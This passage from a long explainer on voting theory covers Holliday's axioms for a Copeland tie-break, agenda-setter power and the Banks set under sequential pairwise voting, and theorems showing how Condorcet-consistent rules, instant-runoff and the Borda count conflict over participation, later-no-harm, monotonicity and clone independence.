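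Holliday proves that, in elections with up to four candidates and no two equal margins, his rule is the only one that meets all five axioms. Most cases of the proof take only a few lines. A Condorcet winner wins by the first axiom because she needs to gain nothing. If three candidates in a cycle all beat a fourth, Win Dominance excludes the fourth, and the first axiom excludes every member of the cycle except the one with the smallest loss.

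The hard case is the pattern of the five-voter election, where A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. The first axiom excludes whichever of A and B has the larger loss, but the proof must also exclude C and D, who have one win each. Suppose D won. By Win Monotonicity, D would still win if D's victory over A and B's victory over C grew by the same large amount. Suppose the contest between A and C is then reversed, so that C beats A by the largest margin of all. C beats D, and beats A by more than D does, so Win Dominance excludes D. The first axiom excludes A and C, who now each have a loss larger than B's only loss, so B wins. But this reversal changed only the contest between A and C, and by Independence of Irrelevant Defeats that cannot move the win from D to B. So D could not have won. A similar argument excludes C.

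The theorem does not cover elections with equal margins, such as the five-voter election. A and B each lose once, by a single vote, so the rule also leaves them tied. Holliday suggests comparing their next-smallest losses, when they have any, and drawing lots if they are still tied.

### Wins against losses

Plain Copeland fails only Rare Ties, and minimax fails only Win Dominance. The choice between Holliday's rule and minimax therefore depends on Win Dominance, which Holliday calls plausibly the least compelling of the five because it can exclude a candidate whose losses are all small.

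Harrison-Trainor gives an election that makes the axiom look attractive. A beats B by 7, B beats C by 9 and C beats A by 11, while D loses to A by 3, to B by 1 and to C by 5. Minimax elects D, who loses every contest, because D's worst loss is the smallest. Holliday's rule elects B. In minimax's defence, six extra voters who rank D first would make D a Condorcet winner, while B would need eight. H. P. Young observed in 1977 that the minimax winner is always the candidate who needs the fewest extra voters, so minimax also elects the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner, if one counts extra voters instead of Klamler's reversed contests. Still, few people would want to explain D's victory to the public. One can reject that result without accepting all of Win Dominance, which also excludes candidates who do beat someone.

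Giving wins priority lets similar candidates change the result, as the previous section described for plain Copeland. Suppose A beats B by 20, C beats A by 10 and B beats C by 2. Holliday's rule and minimax both elect C. Then B2 enters, who loses narrowly to B and gets the same results as B against A and C. A and B now have two wins each and C has one, so Holliday's rule elects A, who has a smaller loss than B. Minimax still elects C, whose worst loss is still 2. The first axiom does not determine whether A or C should win, because C now has two tiny losses and A has one moderate loss, and Holliday designed the axiom not to decide such cases.

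### Five candidates

With five candidates, every candidate can have two wins and two losses, and the winner can then depend on whether the tiebreaker compares candidates' smallest losses or their worst losses. Suppose A loses by 6 and by 2, B loses by 4 and by 4, and everyone else loses by more. An earlier version of Holliday's proposal would elect B, whose worst loss is the smallest. The newer version elects A, who has the smallest single loss, because reversing that one result would give A three wins and first place outright. The two versions disagree only when all five candidates have two wins each, which is extremely improbable. Holliday prefers the newer version partly because it is easier to explain.

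He extends the theorem to five candidates by changing the axioms. The first now concerns how close a candidate is to being the only one with the most wins, instead of how close they are to being a Condorcet winner. He also adds Immunity to Spoilers: if A would win without B in the race, and A beats B, then B's entry cannot make a third candidate win. The Borda tie-break fails this condition, as the Progressive's entry showed, and so does a tie-break limited to the tied candidates.

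The new first axiom assumes much of what a sceptic would dispute. Holliday acknowledges that it takes for granted that a candidate with more wins than anyone else should be elected. In four-candidate elections without pairwise ties, such a candidate is always a Condorcet winner, so there is little to dispute, but with five candidates she may not be. V loses to W by 91 to 9 but has more wins than anyone else, so the extended rule elects V without considering margins, which it uses only to break ties for the most wins.

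### How much depends on the tie-break

A theorem of this kind shows which principles a rule's supporters must accept. Brandt, Dong and Peters also characterise minimax and two of its refinements for three candidates, and Holliday lists characterisations of the Borda count and several Condorcet-consistent rules. He does not present his own theorem as decisive.

Foley and Maskin think the choice of tie-break hardly matters, since nearly every real election has a Condorcet winner. They make an exception for strategic voting, which can create a cycle where sincere ballots would have none. Their Red-Purple-Blue election shows how the tie-break affects the incentive to vote strategically. Purple is the Condorcet winner, but some of the 45 Red voters might insincerely rank Blue above Purple to stop her. Under the plain Borda count, 11 of them are enough to elect Red. Copeland's method with a Borda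 tie-break requires 21, the number needed to create a cycle. The smallest-loss tie-break requires 26, because Purple's loss to Blue must also exceed Red's 10-vote loss to Purple.

More than half of Red's supporters would have to join in, but a party could organise that. For this reason, Foley and Maskin favour a different rule, which Maskin developed with Robbie Robinette. When there is no Condorcet winner, it counts how many different rankings put each candidate first, ignoring any ranking that fewer than 5% of voters submit. The candidate with the lowest count drops out, or the one with the fewest first places if several share the lowest count, and this repeats until one candidate beats all the others who remain. The rule relies on a moderate's supporters splitting over their second choice, which gives her a high count. In the Red-Purple-Blue election, however, all 25 Purple voters rank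 Red second. Purple and Blue therefore both have a count of 1, Purple drops out because Blue has more first places, and Red wins as soon as 21 of his supporters create the cycle.

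## What is proved about voting through an agenda

If no pairwise contest is tied, sequential pairwise voting leaves exactly one candidate, so it does not need the tie-breaks that Copeland's method depends on. When there is no Condorcet winner, the agenda determines which candidate wins, and several theorems describe how much power this gives the person who sets it. All of them assume that there are no pairwise ties.

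### Twelve agendas for one election

In the five-voter election, A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. Four candidates can enter in 24 orders, but swapping the first two doesn't affect the result, so there are 12 different agendas. Each row of the table starts with one pair and shows both orders in which the other two candidates can enter.

| First vote | Then | Winner | Or then | Winner |
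|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C, D | D | D, C | C |
| A against C | B, D | D | D, B | B |
| A against D | B, C | B | C, B | B |
| B against C | A, D | D | D, A | A |
| B against D | A, C | A | C, A | A |
| C against D | A, B | A | B, A | A |

A wins under five agendas, B and D under three each, and C under one. Whoever sets the agenda can elect anyone.

C's win is the hardest to defend, because all five voters rank B above C. When the agenda order is A, B, D, C, candidate A beats B by 3 to 2, D beats A by 3 to 2, and C beats D by 4 to 1, so B never meets C. Copeland's method, IRV and the Borda count cannot elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below another.

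Voters might not notice anything wrong. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that under this way of voting some contests are never held and a majority cycle can never be revealed. Anyone who saw only the three votes above could believe that C would beat everybody.

This problem gets worse with more candidates. The textbook chapter *Sequential pairwise voting* describes an example with three voters and any number of candidates. One voter ranks the candidates in numerical order, the second uses that order but moves the first candidate to the bottom, and the third uses it but moves the last candidate to the top. Each candidate then beats the next one, and the last beats the first. With 100 candidates, all three voters prefer candidate 2 to every candidate from 3 to 99, yet each of those 97 wins under some agenda.

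### Who can win under some agenda

Miller proved in 1977 that a candidate can win under some agenda exactly when she belongs to the Smith set.

The easy half of the proof shows that the winner must come from the Smith set. The first member of the set to enter beats any outsider who has survived to that point, and after that only another member can beat her. Outsiders have no effect on which member wins.

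For the other half, take any member *x* of the Smith set and count the steps from her to each rival, as in Sanver and Selçuk's theorem. She can reach all of them. If some candidates were out of reach, neither *x* nor anyone within her reach could beat them, so they would form a group whose every member beats everyone outside it. Two such groups cannot each contain someone the other lacks, because those two candidates would have to beat each other. The Smith set is the smallest such group, so it would lie entirely among the unreachable candidates, and *x* would not belong to it.

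Now let the candidates enter in order of distance from *x*, with the farthest first and *x* last. Once all the candidates three steps away have entered, one of them is standing. She loses to at least one candidate two steps away, so once that group has entered, one of its members is standing. In the same way, a candidate one step away is standing when *x* enters, and *x* beats everyone in that group. For C, D is one step away, A is two and B is three, so the order is B, A, D, C, which is the only agenda that elects C.

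The theorem implies that, when voting is sincere, the size of the Smith set measures the agenda-setter's power. A candidate in the set can win under some agenda even if its Copeland score is low.

### The advantage of entering late

A winning candidate still wins if she is moved later in the order. Suppose *x* wins, and we swap her with *y*, who comes directly after her. Before the swap, *x* beat the candidate standing when she entered, and then beat *y*. After the swap, *y* faces that candidate first, and *x* beats whichever of them survives. The later votes are unchanged, so *x* still wins. Repeating the swap can move *x* to the end of the order.

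In the table, the last candidate wins under nine of the 12 agendas. D wins whenever it is last and never otherwise. C beats only D, so when C is last it wins only if its final opponent is D. A candidate can also win without going last, as A does from third place under two agendas.

Entering early can make it impossible for a candidate to win. Miller notes that without a Condorcet winner, neither of the first two Smith-set members to enter can win. One loses to the other, and the other would have to beat every remaining member, which would make it a Condorcet winner. A has the most wins of any candidate in the table, but it never wins when it is in the first vote.

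### Brackets with four candidates

A bracket also takes three votes to choose among four candidates, but it is much harder to abuse. It always elects a Copeland winner, whatever the seeding. A Condorcet winner always wins the bracket. If there is no Condorcet winner, nobody has three wins, and the bracket's winner has beaten two opponents, so no candidate has a higher Copeland score.

The five-voter election has three possible brackets:

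- A meets B and C meets D. A and C reach the final, and A wins.
- A meets C and B meets D. A and B reach the final, and A wins.
- A meets D and B meets C. D and B reach the final, and B wins.

C and D cannot win. The seeding decides between A and B, and A has the better chance because it beats B. In the other pattern without a Condorcet winner, three candidates form a cycle and all beat a fourth. Whoever meets the fourth candidate in the semifinal wins the bracket, because the only candidate who beats the winner loses the other semifinal. In Foley's example, the Liberal, the Populist and the Opportunist form the cycle, and whichever of them drew the Progressive would win.

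This protection does not extend to larger brackets. Consider the five-voter election with four weak candidates added, all of whom every voter ranks below A, B, C and D. In the first round, A beats B, while C and D each beat a weak candidate and the other two weak candidates meet. In the second round, D beats A, and C beats the remaining weak candidate. C then beats D in the final by 4 to 1, although every voter prefers B to C and C has five pairwise wins, against six each for A and B. C's victory depends on A eliminating B, D eliminating A and C eliminating D, which takes three rounds, but a bracket of four has only two.

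The winner of a bracket of *n* candidates is guaranteed only log₂ *n* wins, one for each round, and *Computing with voting trees* (2012) notes that some patterns of results leave her with exactly that number. With 16 candidates, she may have only four wins, while a Copeland winner must have at least eight.

### Voters who look ahead

Everything so far assumes sincere voting, but with the order A, B, D, C, one voter does better by voting insincerely. She ranks D, A, B, C. If she votes sincerely, she helps D beat A in the second vote, and D then loses to C, her last choice. If she votes for A instead, A survives by 3 to 2 and then beats C by 3 to 2.

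To find out what happens when every voter thinks like this, one starts with the last vote and works backwards:

- In the last vote, C meets whoever is standing. A or B would beat C, and D would lose to it.
- In the second vote, D meets A or B. Choosing D now amounts to choosing C. Against A, the real choice is between A and C, and A wins by 3 to 2. Against B, it is between B and C, and B wins by 5 to 0.
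- In the first vote, choosing A leads to A winning and choosing B leads to B winning. A wins by 3 to 2.

Robin Farquharson began the study of sophisticated voting in a work completed in 1958 and published in 1969. Sophisticated voters choose strategically and expect others to do the same. Farquharson found the outcome by eliminating inferior strategies one round at a time. *A multistage game representation of sophisticated voting for binary procedures* (McKelvey and Niemi, 1978) gave a formal account of a simpler method, backward induction, which works backwards from the final vote. Earlier works had anticipated this method.

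If the number of voters is odd, no voter is indifferent between candidates, and voters anticipate the later votes, a Condorcet winner wins under any sequence of two-way majority votes. A majority chooses her in any final vote where she is available, and at each earlier vote a majority prefers the option that leads to her. If there is no Condorcet winner, the outcome belongs to the Smith set.

The bracket also keeps its advantage with four candidates. If the semifinals are held one after the other, the three brackets give six cases, since either semifinal can come first. In the five-voter election, working backwards gives A as the winner in four cases and B in two. When three candidates form a cycle and the fourth is weak, one of the three wins, and all three are Copeland winners.

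These results depend on strong assumptions. Voters must know enough about one another's preferences to predict every later vote, which Miller considers less plausible as agendas get longer. Each voter must also avoid any strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Without this condition, any outcome could be stable, because if everyone votes the same way, no single voter can change the result.

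The method also leaves out deals between voters. In the example, three voters prefer D to A and could elect D by voting together in the last two votes. But two of them prefer C to D, and once D reaches the last vote against C, either one can elect C by breaking the deal. The third voter, who likes C least, has good reason not to trust them.

### The Banks set

Shepsle and Weingast (1981), in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, studied what fully strategic voters do under different agenda rules. The published version of 1984 contains a quick way to find the outcome of sequential pairwise voting with such voters. A list starts with the last candidate on the agenda. Each earlier candidate, taken in reverse order, joins the list if they beat everyone already on it. The last to join wins. For the order A, B, D, C, the list starts with C.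 D loses to C and stays off, B beats C and joins, and A beats both B and C and wins.

The last three candidates show why this works. Suppose *s* is standing when *y* enters, and only *z* is still to come. If *y* loses to *z*, choosing *y* amounts to choosing *z*, so *s* wins if it beats *z*. If *y* beats *z*, choosing *y* elects *y*, and *s* must beat both to win. This is because if *s* loses to *z*, the voters are choosing between *z* and *y*, and they pick *y*. The same reasoning applies at each earlier vote.

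Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control*, used the list to determine who can win under some agenda. He defined a chain as a ranked group of candidates in which each one beats everyone below her. A candidate can win exactly when she heads a chain and every candidate outside it loses to at least one member.

The finished list is always a chain of this kind. Conversely, for any such chain, the agenda-setter can put everyone else first on the agenda, followed by the chain from top to bottom. Working backwards through this agenda adds the whole chain to the list and nobody else, so the candidate at the top of the chain wins.

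The candidates who can win in this way make up the Banks set, a name Miller, Grofman and Feld proposed in *Cycle avoiding trajectories*. In the five-voter election, the set is A, B and D. A heads the chain A, B, C, and the only outsider, D, loses to B. B heads the chain B, C, D, and the only outsider, A, loses to D. D heads the chain D, A, and both outsiders, B and C, lose to A. C is not in the set because it beats only D, and B beats both C and D.

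With strategic voters, the outcome in this election depends only on who comes last:

| Last on the agenda | Winner if voters look ahead | Winners if voters are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| A | D | A, A, A |
| B | A | B, B, A |
| C | A | C, B, A |
| D | B | D, D, D |

Since each candidate comes last under three agendas, A now wins under six, B and D under three each, and C under none. Looking ahead changes the winner under 10 of the 12 agendas. Miller reports that whenever this happens, a majority prefers the new winner to the old one, and the new winner comes earlier in the order.

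Strategic voting, in which voters look ahead, therefore reverses the position effect. Moving a candidate earlier never hurts her, and the last candidate wins only if she is a Condorcet winner. Miller and colleagues call sincere and strategic voting mirror images, one based on "memory" and the other on "foresight". In parliaments that put the status quo last, sincere voting favours it but strategic voting does not.

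No candidate covers a member of the Banks set. If *y* covered *x*, then *y* would beat *x* and everyone *x* beats, so *y* could be added to the top of any chain that *x* heads, and no such chain would be maximal. Strategic voters therefore never elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival. Miller had proved in 1980 that the winner is always uncovered, and Banks showed that some uncovered candidates cannot win.

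In his nine-candidate example, one uncovered candidate beats four others, three of whom form a cycle. A chain cannot contain all three, and whichever one it leaves out, some candidate outside the chain beats everyone in it. If one result within the cycle were reversed, the uncovered candidate could win, even though the set of uncovered candidates would stay the same.

### Strategic voters and Copeland winners

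Voters who look ahead do not always elect a Copeland winner. D wins when A comes last in the agenda, although D has one pairwise win and A and B each have two. It can even happen that no Copeland winner is among the candidates who can win when voters look ahead. In Moulin's thirteen-candidate election, described earlier, the only Copeland winner, *a*, beats nine weak candidates and loses to *b*, *c* and *d*, and each weak candidate is covered by at least one of these three.

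In any chain headed by *a*, the next candidate down is a weak one. The strong candidate who covers her beats her, everyone below her and *a*, so *a* is not in the Banks set and no agenda can elect *a* if voters look ahead. Hudry (1999) proved in *A smallest tournament for which the Banks set and the Copeland set are disjoint* that thirteen is the smallest number of candidates for which the Banks set can contain no Copeland winner. With twelve or fewer, at least one Copeland winner is always in the Banks set, though the agenda-setter might prefer to elect someone else.

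An agenda-setter who faces strategic voters can also influence the outcome by choosing which proposals to include. Suppose B is the status quo and has to come first, and she wants D, which loses to B by 4 to 1. She can propose D next and A last. If B survives the first vote, A will beat it, and if D survives, D will beat A. Strategic voters therefore treat the first vote as a choice between A and D, so D wins by 3 to 2.

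In general, she can get any candidate that the status quo does not cover, according to a theorem of Shepsle and Weingast. Here that excludes only C. The Banks set is relevant again if voters can also influence which proposals come up. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton show that it describes the equilibrium outcomes under the amendment procedure when the agenda results from strategic choices.

With many candidates, an agenda-setter may struggle to work out which outcomes she can achieve. Finding the Smith set is easy, but Woeginger proved in 2003 that deciding whether a given candidate is in the Banks set is NP-complete. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) shows that computing the Banks set remains NP-hard with as few as five voters. With the handful of options in a typical committee vote, she can try every order.

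### The amendment and successive procedures

All these results about the Banks set concern the amendment procedure, the parliamentary name for sequential pairwise voting. The successive procedure instead takes proposals one at a time until the chamber accepts one, and each vote compares one proposal with all the remaining ones together. A Condorcet winner can lose under this procedure if voters are sincere, because a proposal can beat every rival one-on-one without being the favourite of a majority.

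The meaning of sincere voting is also less clear in this procedure. Under Farquharson's definition, a voter says yes only if the proposal is her favourite among those still available. Under another reading, she says yes to any proposal she prefers to the status quo. Miller points out that the two readings favour opposite ends of the agenda.

The 100-voter election from the first section, in which Purple is the Condorcet winner, illustrates the difference. Let Blue be the status quo, which stays in place if the chamber rejects both Red and Purple.

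| Order | Yes only to one's favourite | Yes to anything better than Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Purple, then Red | Red | Purple |
| Red, then Purple | Purple | Red |

In the upper row, only 25 voters favour Purple most, so the chamber rejects it and then chooses Red over Blue by 70 to 30. In the lower row, Red fails with 45 supporters, and Purple then beats Blue. On the other reading, the chamber accepts whichever of Red and Purple comes first, because 70 voters prefer Red to Blue and 70 prefer Purple to Blue.

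Kleiner and Moldovanu showed in 2017 that sincere voting on Farquharson's definition elects the Condorcet winner if preferences are single-peaked and every vote divides the remaining proposals into two adjacent groups on the line. Voting for the group that contains one's favourite is then a best response as long as everybody else does the same, so voters need no information about each other. In the successive procedure, this requires each proposal voted on to be at one end of those remaining. Starting with Red meets this condition, but starting with Purple does not, because Red and Blue lie on either side of it.

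If voters look ahead, the successive procedure also elects the Condorcet winner. When Purple comes first, voters know that rejecting it leads to Red, so Purple passes by 55 to 45. Without a Condorcet winner, though, the procedure's guarantee is weaker than the amendment procedure's. The outcome is the same as under sincere sequential pairwise voting in reverse order, where the last two proposals meet, the winner meets the one before, and so on. Every member of the Smith set can therefore win, even one that every voter ranks below another proposal. If the five voters consider C, D, A and B in that order, they accept C by 4 to 1 because they expect D to win otherwise. The same voters would never elect C under the amendment procedure.

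The successive procedure gives the agenda-setter more options when voters are sincere, too. According to *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025), work by Black and Miller implies that any candidate who can win under the amendment procedure with some agenda can also win under the successive procedure with some agenda. The reverse is not true, since Red can win only under the successive procedure.

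Even the amendment procedure is Condorcet-consistent under sincere voting only if every vote is between two specific options. Suppose members propose two amendments that the chamber could adopt together. The five possible outcomes are the status quo and the bill with neither, either or both amendments, but there are only three votes. The vote on the first amendment is then between two pairs of bills, those with the amendment and those without it. A member whose favourite is the bill with only the first amendment votes for that amendment, even if she would rather have only the second than both. Miller shows that a Condorcet winner can therefore lose, unless members' views on each amendment don't depend on whether the other passes.

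Many legislative agendas fit neither textbook procedure, as *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) points out, and they can lead to different outcomes. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* shows that allowing for all the common parliamentary forms increases the agenda's influence, even when voters are strategic.

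## Theorems that separate pairwise rules from instant-runoff and Borda

Supporters of IRV and the Borda count can accept every theorem about Copeland's method and agendas and still prefer their own rule. They object that any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner must break other principles that sound just as reasonable. IRV and the Borda count each keep some of those principles and break others. Several of these conflicts are provably unavoidable, so changing the tie-break or agenda cannot remove them.

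### Voters who would do better to stay home

A rule satisfies participation if it avoids the no-show paradox, meaning that voting sincerely never gives a voter a worse result than staying home. The Borda count satisfies participation because a ballot gives each candidate more points than it gives anyone ranked lower. If *x* would win without a voter's ballot, adding it can only let a candidate she prefers to *x* overtake *x*.

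IRV fails the participation criterion with as few as three candidates. Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, gives an example for the two-round runoff, which elects the same candidate as IRV when only three are running. Four voters rank A > B > C, three rank B > C > A, three rank C > B > A, and one ranks C > A > B. B has the fewest first places and drops out, and C beats A by 7 to 4. If two of the A voters had stayed home, A would have dropped out instead and B would have beaten C by 5 to 4, so by voting, those two got their last choice, C, instead of their second, B.

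Copeland's method can do this too. In the 100-voter election from the section on Copeland's score, V wins with three pairwise wins despite losing to W by 91 to 9. W loses only to Y and Z, each by 51 to 49. If three more people vote, all ranking V first and W second, W beats Y and Z by 52 to 51 and becomes the Condorcet winner, so V loses because its three new supporters voted.

In sequential pairwise voting, voters can get a worse result by voting than by abstaining, even in an election with only seven voters. In one example, two voters rank A, B, C; three rank B, C, A; and two rank C, A, B. If A meets B first, A wins 4 to 3 and then loses to C 5 to 2. If the two voters who rank A first had abstained, B, whom they prefer to C, would have beaten both A and C by 3 to 2.

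Moulin proved in 1988 that no Condorcet-consistent rule can avoid this problem when there are at least four candidates and at least 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, reduced the 25 voters to 12. They used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and turned its output into a proof short enough to check by hand. It starts with ten voters:

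| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, D, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B, D |
| 2 | D, C, A, B |

Suppose a Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies participation. Then the winner stays the same if we add a voter who ranks the winner first or remove one who ranks the winner last. Swapping the names A and D, and also B and C, leaves the table unchanged, so we only need to show that neither A nor B can win. The same argument then excludes C and D.

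- Suppose A or B wins, and add two voters who rank A, B, C, D. They cannot do worse by voting, so the winner is still A or B.
- If it is A, remove two of the voters who rank B, D, C, A, and add one who ranks A, C, D, B. A must still win. But C now beats every rival by 6 to 5, a contradiction.
- If it is B, remove one voter who ranks D, C, A, B, which leaves B the winner. Then remove two who rank C, A, B, D. They cannot gain by leaving, so the winner is now B or D.
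- If it is still B, add two voters who rank B, A, D, C. B must still win, but A is now the Condorcet winner.
- If it is D, remove one voter who ranks A, B, C, D and add three who rank D, C, B, A. D must still win, but B is now the Condorcet winner.

The proof never uses more than 12 voters, and it extends to elections with more than four candidates by placing the extra ones at the bottom of every ballot. The bound is exact, because the solver also found a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation for four candidates and up to 11 voters. That rule is a look-up table covering about 1.2 million possible pairwise results, so it serves more to show that such a rule exists than for a committee to use. It agrees with minimax in 99.8% of cases, although no rule that always elects a minimax winner can satisfy participation with four candidates and seven voters.

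Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, voting can backfire in this way only if at least one of the two elections, with or without the extra ballots, has no Condorcet winner. Suppose *x* is the Condorcet winner without some group of like-minded voters, and a different candidate *y* is the Condorcet winner with them. Their ballots turned *y*'s loss to *x* into a win, so they prefer *y*. Under IRV, voting can backfire even when both elections have a Condorcet winner. In Felsenthal's example, B is the Condorcet winner whether or not the two A voters turn out.

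*Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017) dismisses the participation criterion partly for this reason, adding that anyone hoping to exploit a failure would need to know how others are voting. That is a good reply to worries about manipulation, but it does less to address the harm to voters who turn out in good faith and get a worse result without knowing it.

A weaker requirement, positive involvement, is that extra voters who rank the winner first must not make her lose. Minimax meets it but can elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (2026) proves that no rule can always elect a Condorcet winner, never elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest, satisfy positive involvement and also guarantee that a few extra ballots can break any tie.

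### Second choices that hurt the first

Later-no-harm means adding a lower choice to a ballot never hurts a candidate already on it. IRV satisfies it because a ballot counts for its second choice only after its first choice has dropped out. Reordering the lower choices cannot hurt a higher one either, as *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) proves for the single transferable vote, the multi-seat version of IRV.

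No Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies later-no-harm. The mathematician Douglas Woodall (1996), in *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules*, uses an election with 15 voters to prove this:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A only |
| 3 | B only |
| 3 | C only |
| 2 | A, C, B |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 2 | C, B, A |

B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by 7 to 5. Suppose a Condorcet-consistent rule elects A, or gives A some chance in a lottery. If the three voters who ranked only A add B as their second choice, B beats C by 8 to 7 and still beats A, so the rule must now elect B. The ballots are symmetric among the three candidates, so the same argument applies if the rule elects B or C.

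Hugh Warren, a council member of Britain's Electoral Reform Society, constructed an election with 99 voters in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each by 50 to 49. If the rule elects A, a single voter who ranked A, C, B could make B the Condorcet winner by swapping C and B.

The Borda count also fails. In the Red-Purple-Blue election, Red would win if all 45 Red voters ranked only Red, whether unranked candidates share the unused points or get nothing. Purple wins when those voters list Purple second.

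Supporters of IRV worry that voters who understand this will leave their second choices blank, and pairwise counts need those choices. But a rule that ignores a voter's second choice until the first is eliminated can eliminate a compromise candidate too early, as IRV does with Purple. The philosopher Michael Dummett thought later-no-harm was an unreasonable requirement. Woodall himself recommended replacing IRV with his own rule, which violates later-no-harm but satisfies participation. His rule also elects any candidate whom a majority of voters rank first, so participation is compatible with majority rule in this narrow sense, although it conflicts with always electing the Condorcet winner.

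### Extra support that makes a candidate lose

A rule is monotonic if moving a candidate up on some ballots, without changing the order of the others, never makes her lose. IRV is not. Felsenthal's example has 17 voters:

| Ranking | Voters | After two voters move B up |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 0 |

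A has five first places and B and C have six each, so A drops out and B beats C by 9 to 8. Now suppose the two voters who rank C, B, A move B to the top. B then has eight first places, but C has only four and drops out before A does. C's votes go to A, who beats B by 9 to 8. B loses because the extra support eliminated C, whom B would have beaten, instead of A.

Under Copeland's method, moving a winner *x* up on some ballots cannot make *x* lose, because it cannot worsen *x*'s pairwise results and it leaves every contest between two other candidates unchanged. The same reasoning covers sequential pairwise voting, where *x* meets the same opponents as before and does at least as well against each. Under the Borda count, *x* gains points and no other candidate does.

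IRV fails monotonicity and participation because it combines two guarantees. The first is that a voter's later choices can neither hurt nor help their earlier ones. The second is that if more than half of the voters rank the same group of candidates above everyone else, in whatever order, a member of that group wins. Woodall (1997), in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, proves that no rule with both guarantees is monotonic or satisfies participation, as long as the rule treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, depends only on the proportions of the ballots and rarely produces ties. Electing the candidate with the most first places is monotonic and keeps the first guarantee, but it lacks the second.

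### Similar candidates

Suppose every voter ranks two similar candidates next to each other, in either order. Ideally, whether one or both of them run should not affect the other candidates' chances of winning.

IRV has this property. Two similar candidates may split first places while both are in the race, but when one drops out, the ballots that ranked it first pass to the other, which then has exactly the first places that a single candidate would have had. If a single candidate would have been the next to drop out, the two drop out one after the other, and everyone else leaves in the same order.

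Copeland's method is not independent of clones, because a candidate who beats one rival gains extra wins when similar rivals enter, though this does no harm when there is a Condorcet winner. In sequential pairwise voting, the effect of adding a similar candidate depends on the agenda. One who enters immediately after the original changes nothing, but one who enters later may win after the original has lost. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the agenda is C, A, B. A loses to C, and B then beats C. If a second version of A enters last, it beats B and wins.

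Under the Borda count, a party can gain by nominating more candidates. In the 60/40 election, every voter ranks C immediately below B, and B beats A only because C is running.

### Why a Condorcet winner is never last under Borda

The Borda count takes some account of pairwise results. It never ranks a Condorcet winner last, and it never elects a candidate who loses every pairwise contest. Suppose there are *n* voters and *m* candidates, and last place earns 0 points. The voters give out *nm*(*m* − 1)/2 points in all, an average of *n*(*m* − 1)/2 per candidate. A candidate's total equals the number of votes she receives in her *m* − 1 pairwise contests. A Condorcet winner receives more than *n*/2 votes in each contest, so her total is above the average and someone else's must be below it. A candidate who loses every contest receives fewer than *n*/2 votes in each, so her total is below the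 average and someone else's must be above it.

The guarantee is weak, because a candidate who beats every other one head-to-head can still finish third of four under Borda. Suppose 26 voters rank A, B, C, D; 25 rank A, C, B, D; 25 rank B, C, D, A; and 24 rank C, B, D, A. A beats every other candidate because 51 of the 100 voters rank A first. The Borda totals are 200 for B, 198 for C, 153 for A and 49 for D, which puts A just above the average of 150.

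In 1883 Edward Nanson used the same fact to make the Borda count Condorcet-consistent. His rule removes every candidate whose total is at or below the average, recalculates the totals without them, and repeats. A Condorcet winner always survives. In this example, the rule removes D first. A then has 102 points against 100 for B and 98 for C, and wins.

### The case for counting whole rankings

The mathematician Donald Saari, the best-known modern defender of the Borda count, argues that pairwise counts discard the information that each voter has a consistent ranking. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. Three voters with inconsistent preferences could produce the same counts if two of them preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the third had the opposite preference on each pair. On Saari's view,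 a rule that cannot distinguish these two groups ignores important information.

An election that Condorcet himself invented shows what difference this makes:

| Ranking | Voters | After removing balanced groups |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 29 | 28 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count elects B, with 109 points to A's 101. Saari looks for balanced groups of voters, in which every candidate has the same number of first, second and third places. One such group has ten voters for each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and another has one voter for each of the other three rankings. He treats these 33 votes as a tie and sets them aside. The other 48 voters all rank C last, and they prefer B to A by 28 to 20.

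The same election shows that Condorcet-consistency conflicts with a principle Felsenthal calls reinforcement, which requires that a candidate who wins in two separate districts also win when they merge. If the 48 voters form one district and the 33 form another, B wins the first, and the second is a three-way tie under any rule that treats candidates alike. When the districts merge, A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count satisfies reinforcement because each candidate's points add up across districts. IRV, like Condorcet-consistent rules, violates it, and Felsenthal gives an example in which two districts each elect B under IRV but together elect A.

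The reply to Saari is that the balanced groups are balanced only because C is running. In the larger group, 20 of the 30 voters prefer A to B. The group looks tied because of where its voters rank C, who loses to both A and B by wide margins. If C withdrew, A would beat B by 41 to 40 under every rule, including the Borda count, so Saari's method lets a minor candidate decide between two major ones.

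Foley and Maskin note that the Borda count satisfies a weaker version of Arrow's independence condition, which they consider arguably more justifiable than the original. In Maskin's version, the order of A and B may also depend on how many candidates each voter ranks between them. This allows C's withdrawal to change the order of A and B, so the condition will persuade only people who already think that number is evidence of how strongly a voter feels.

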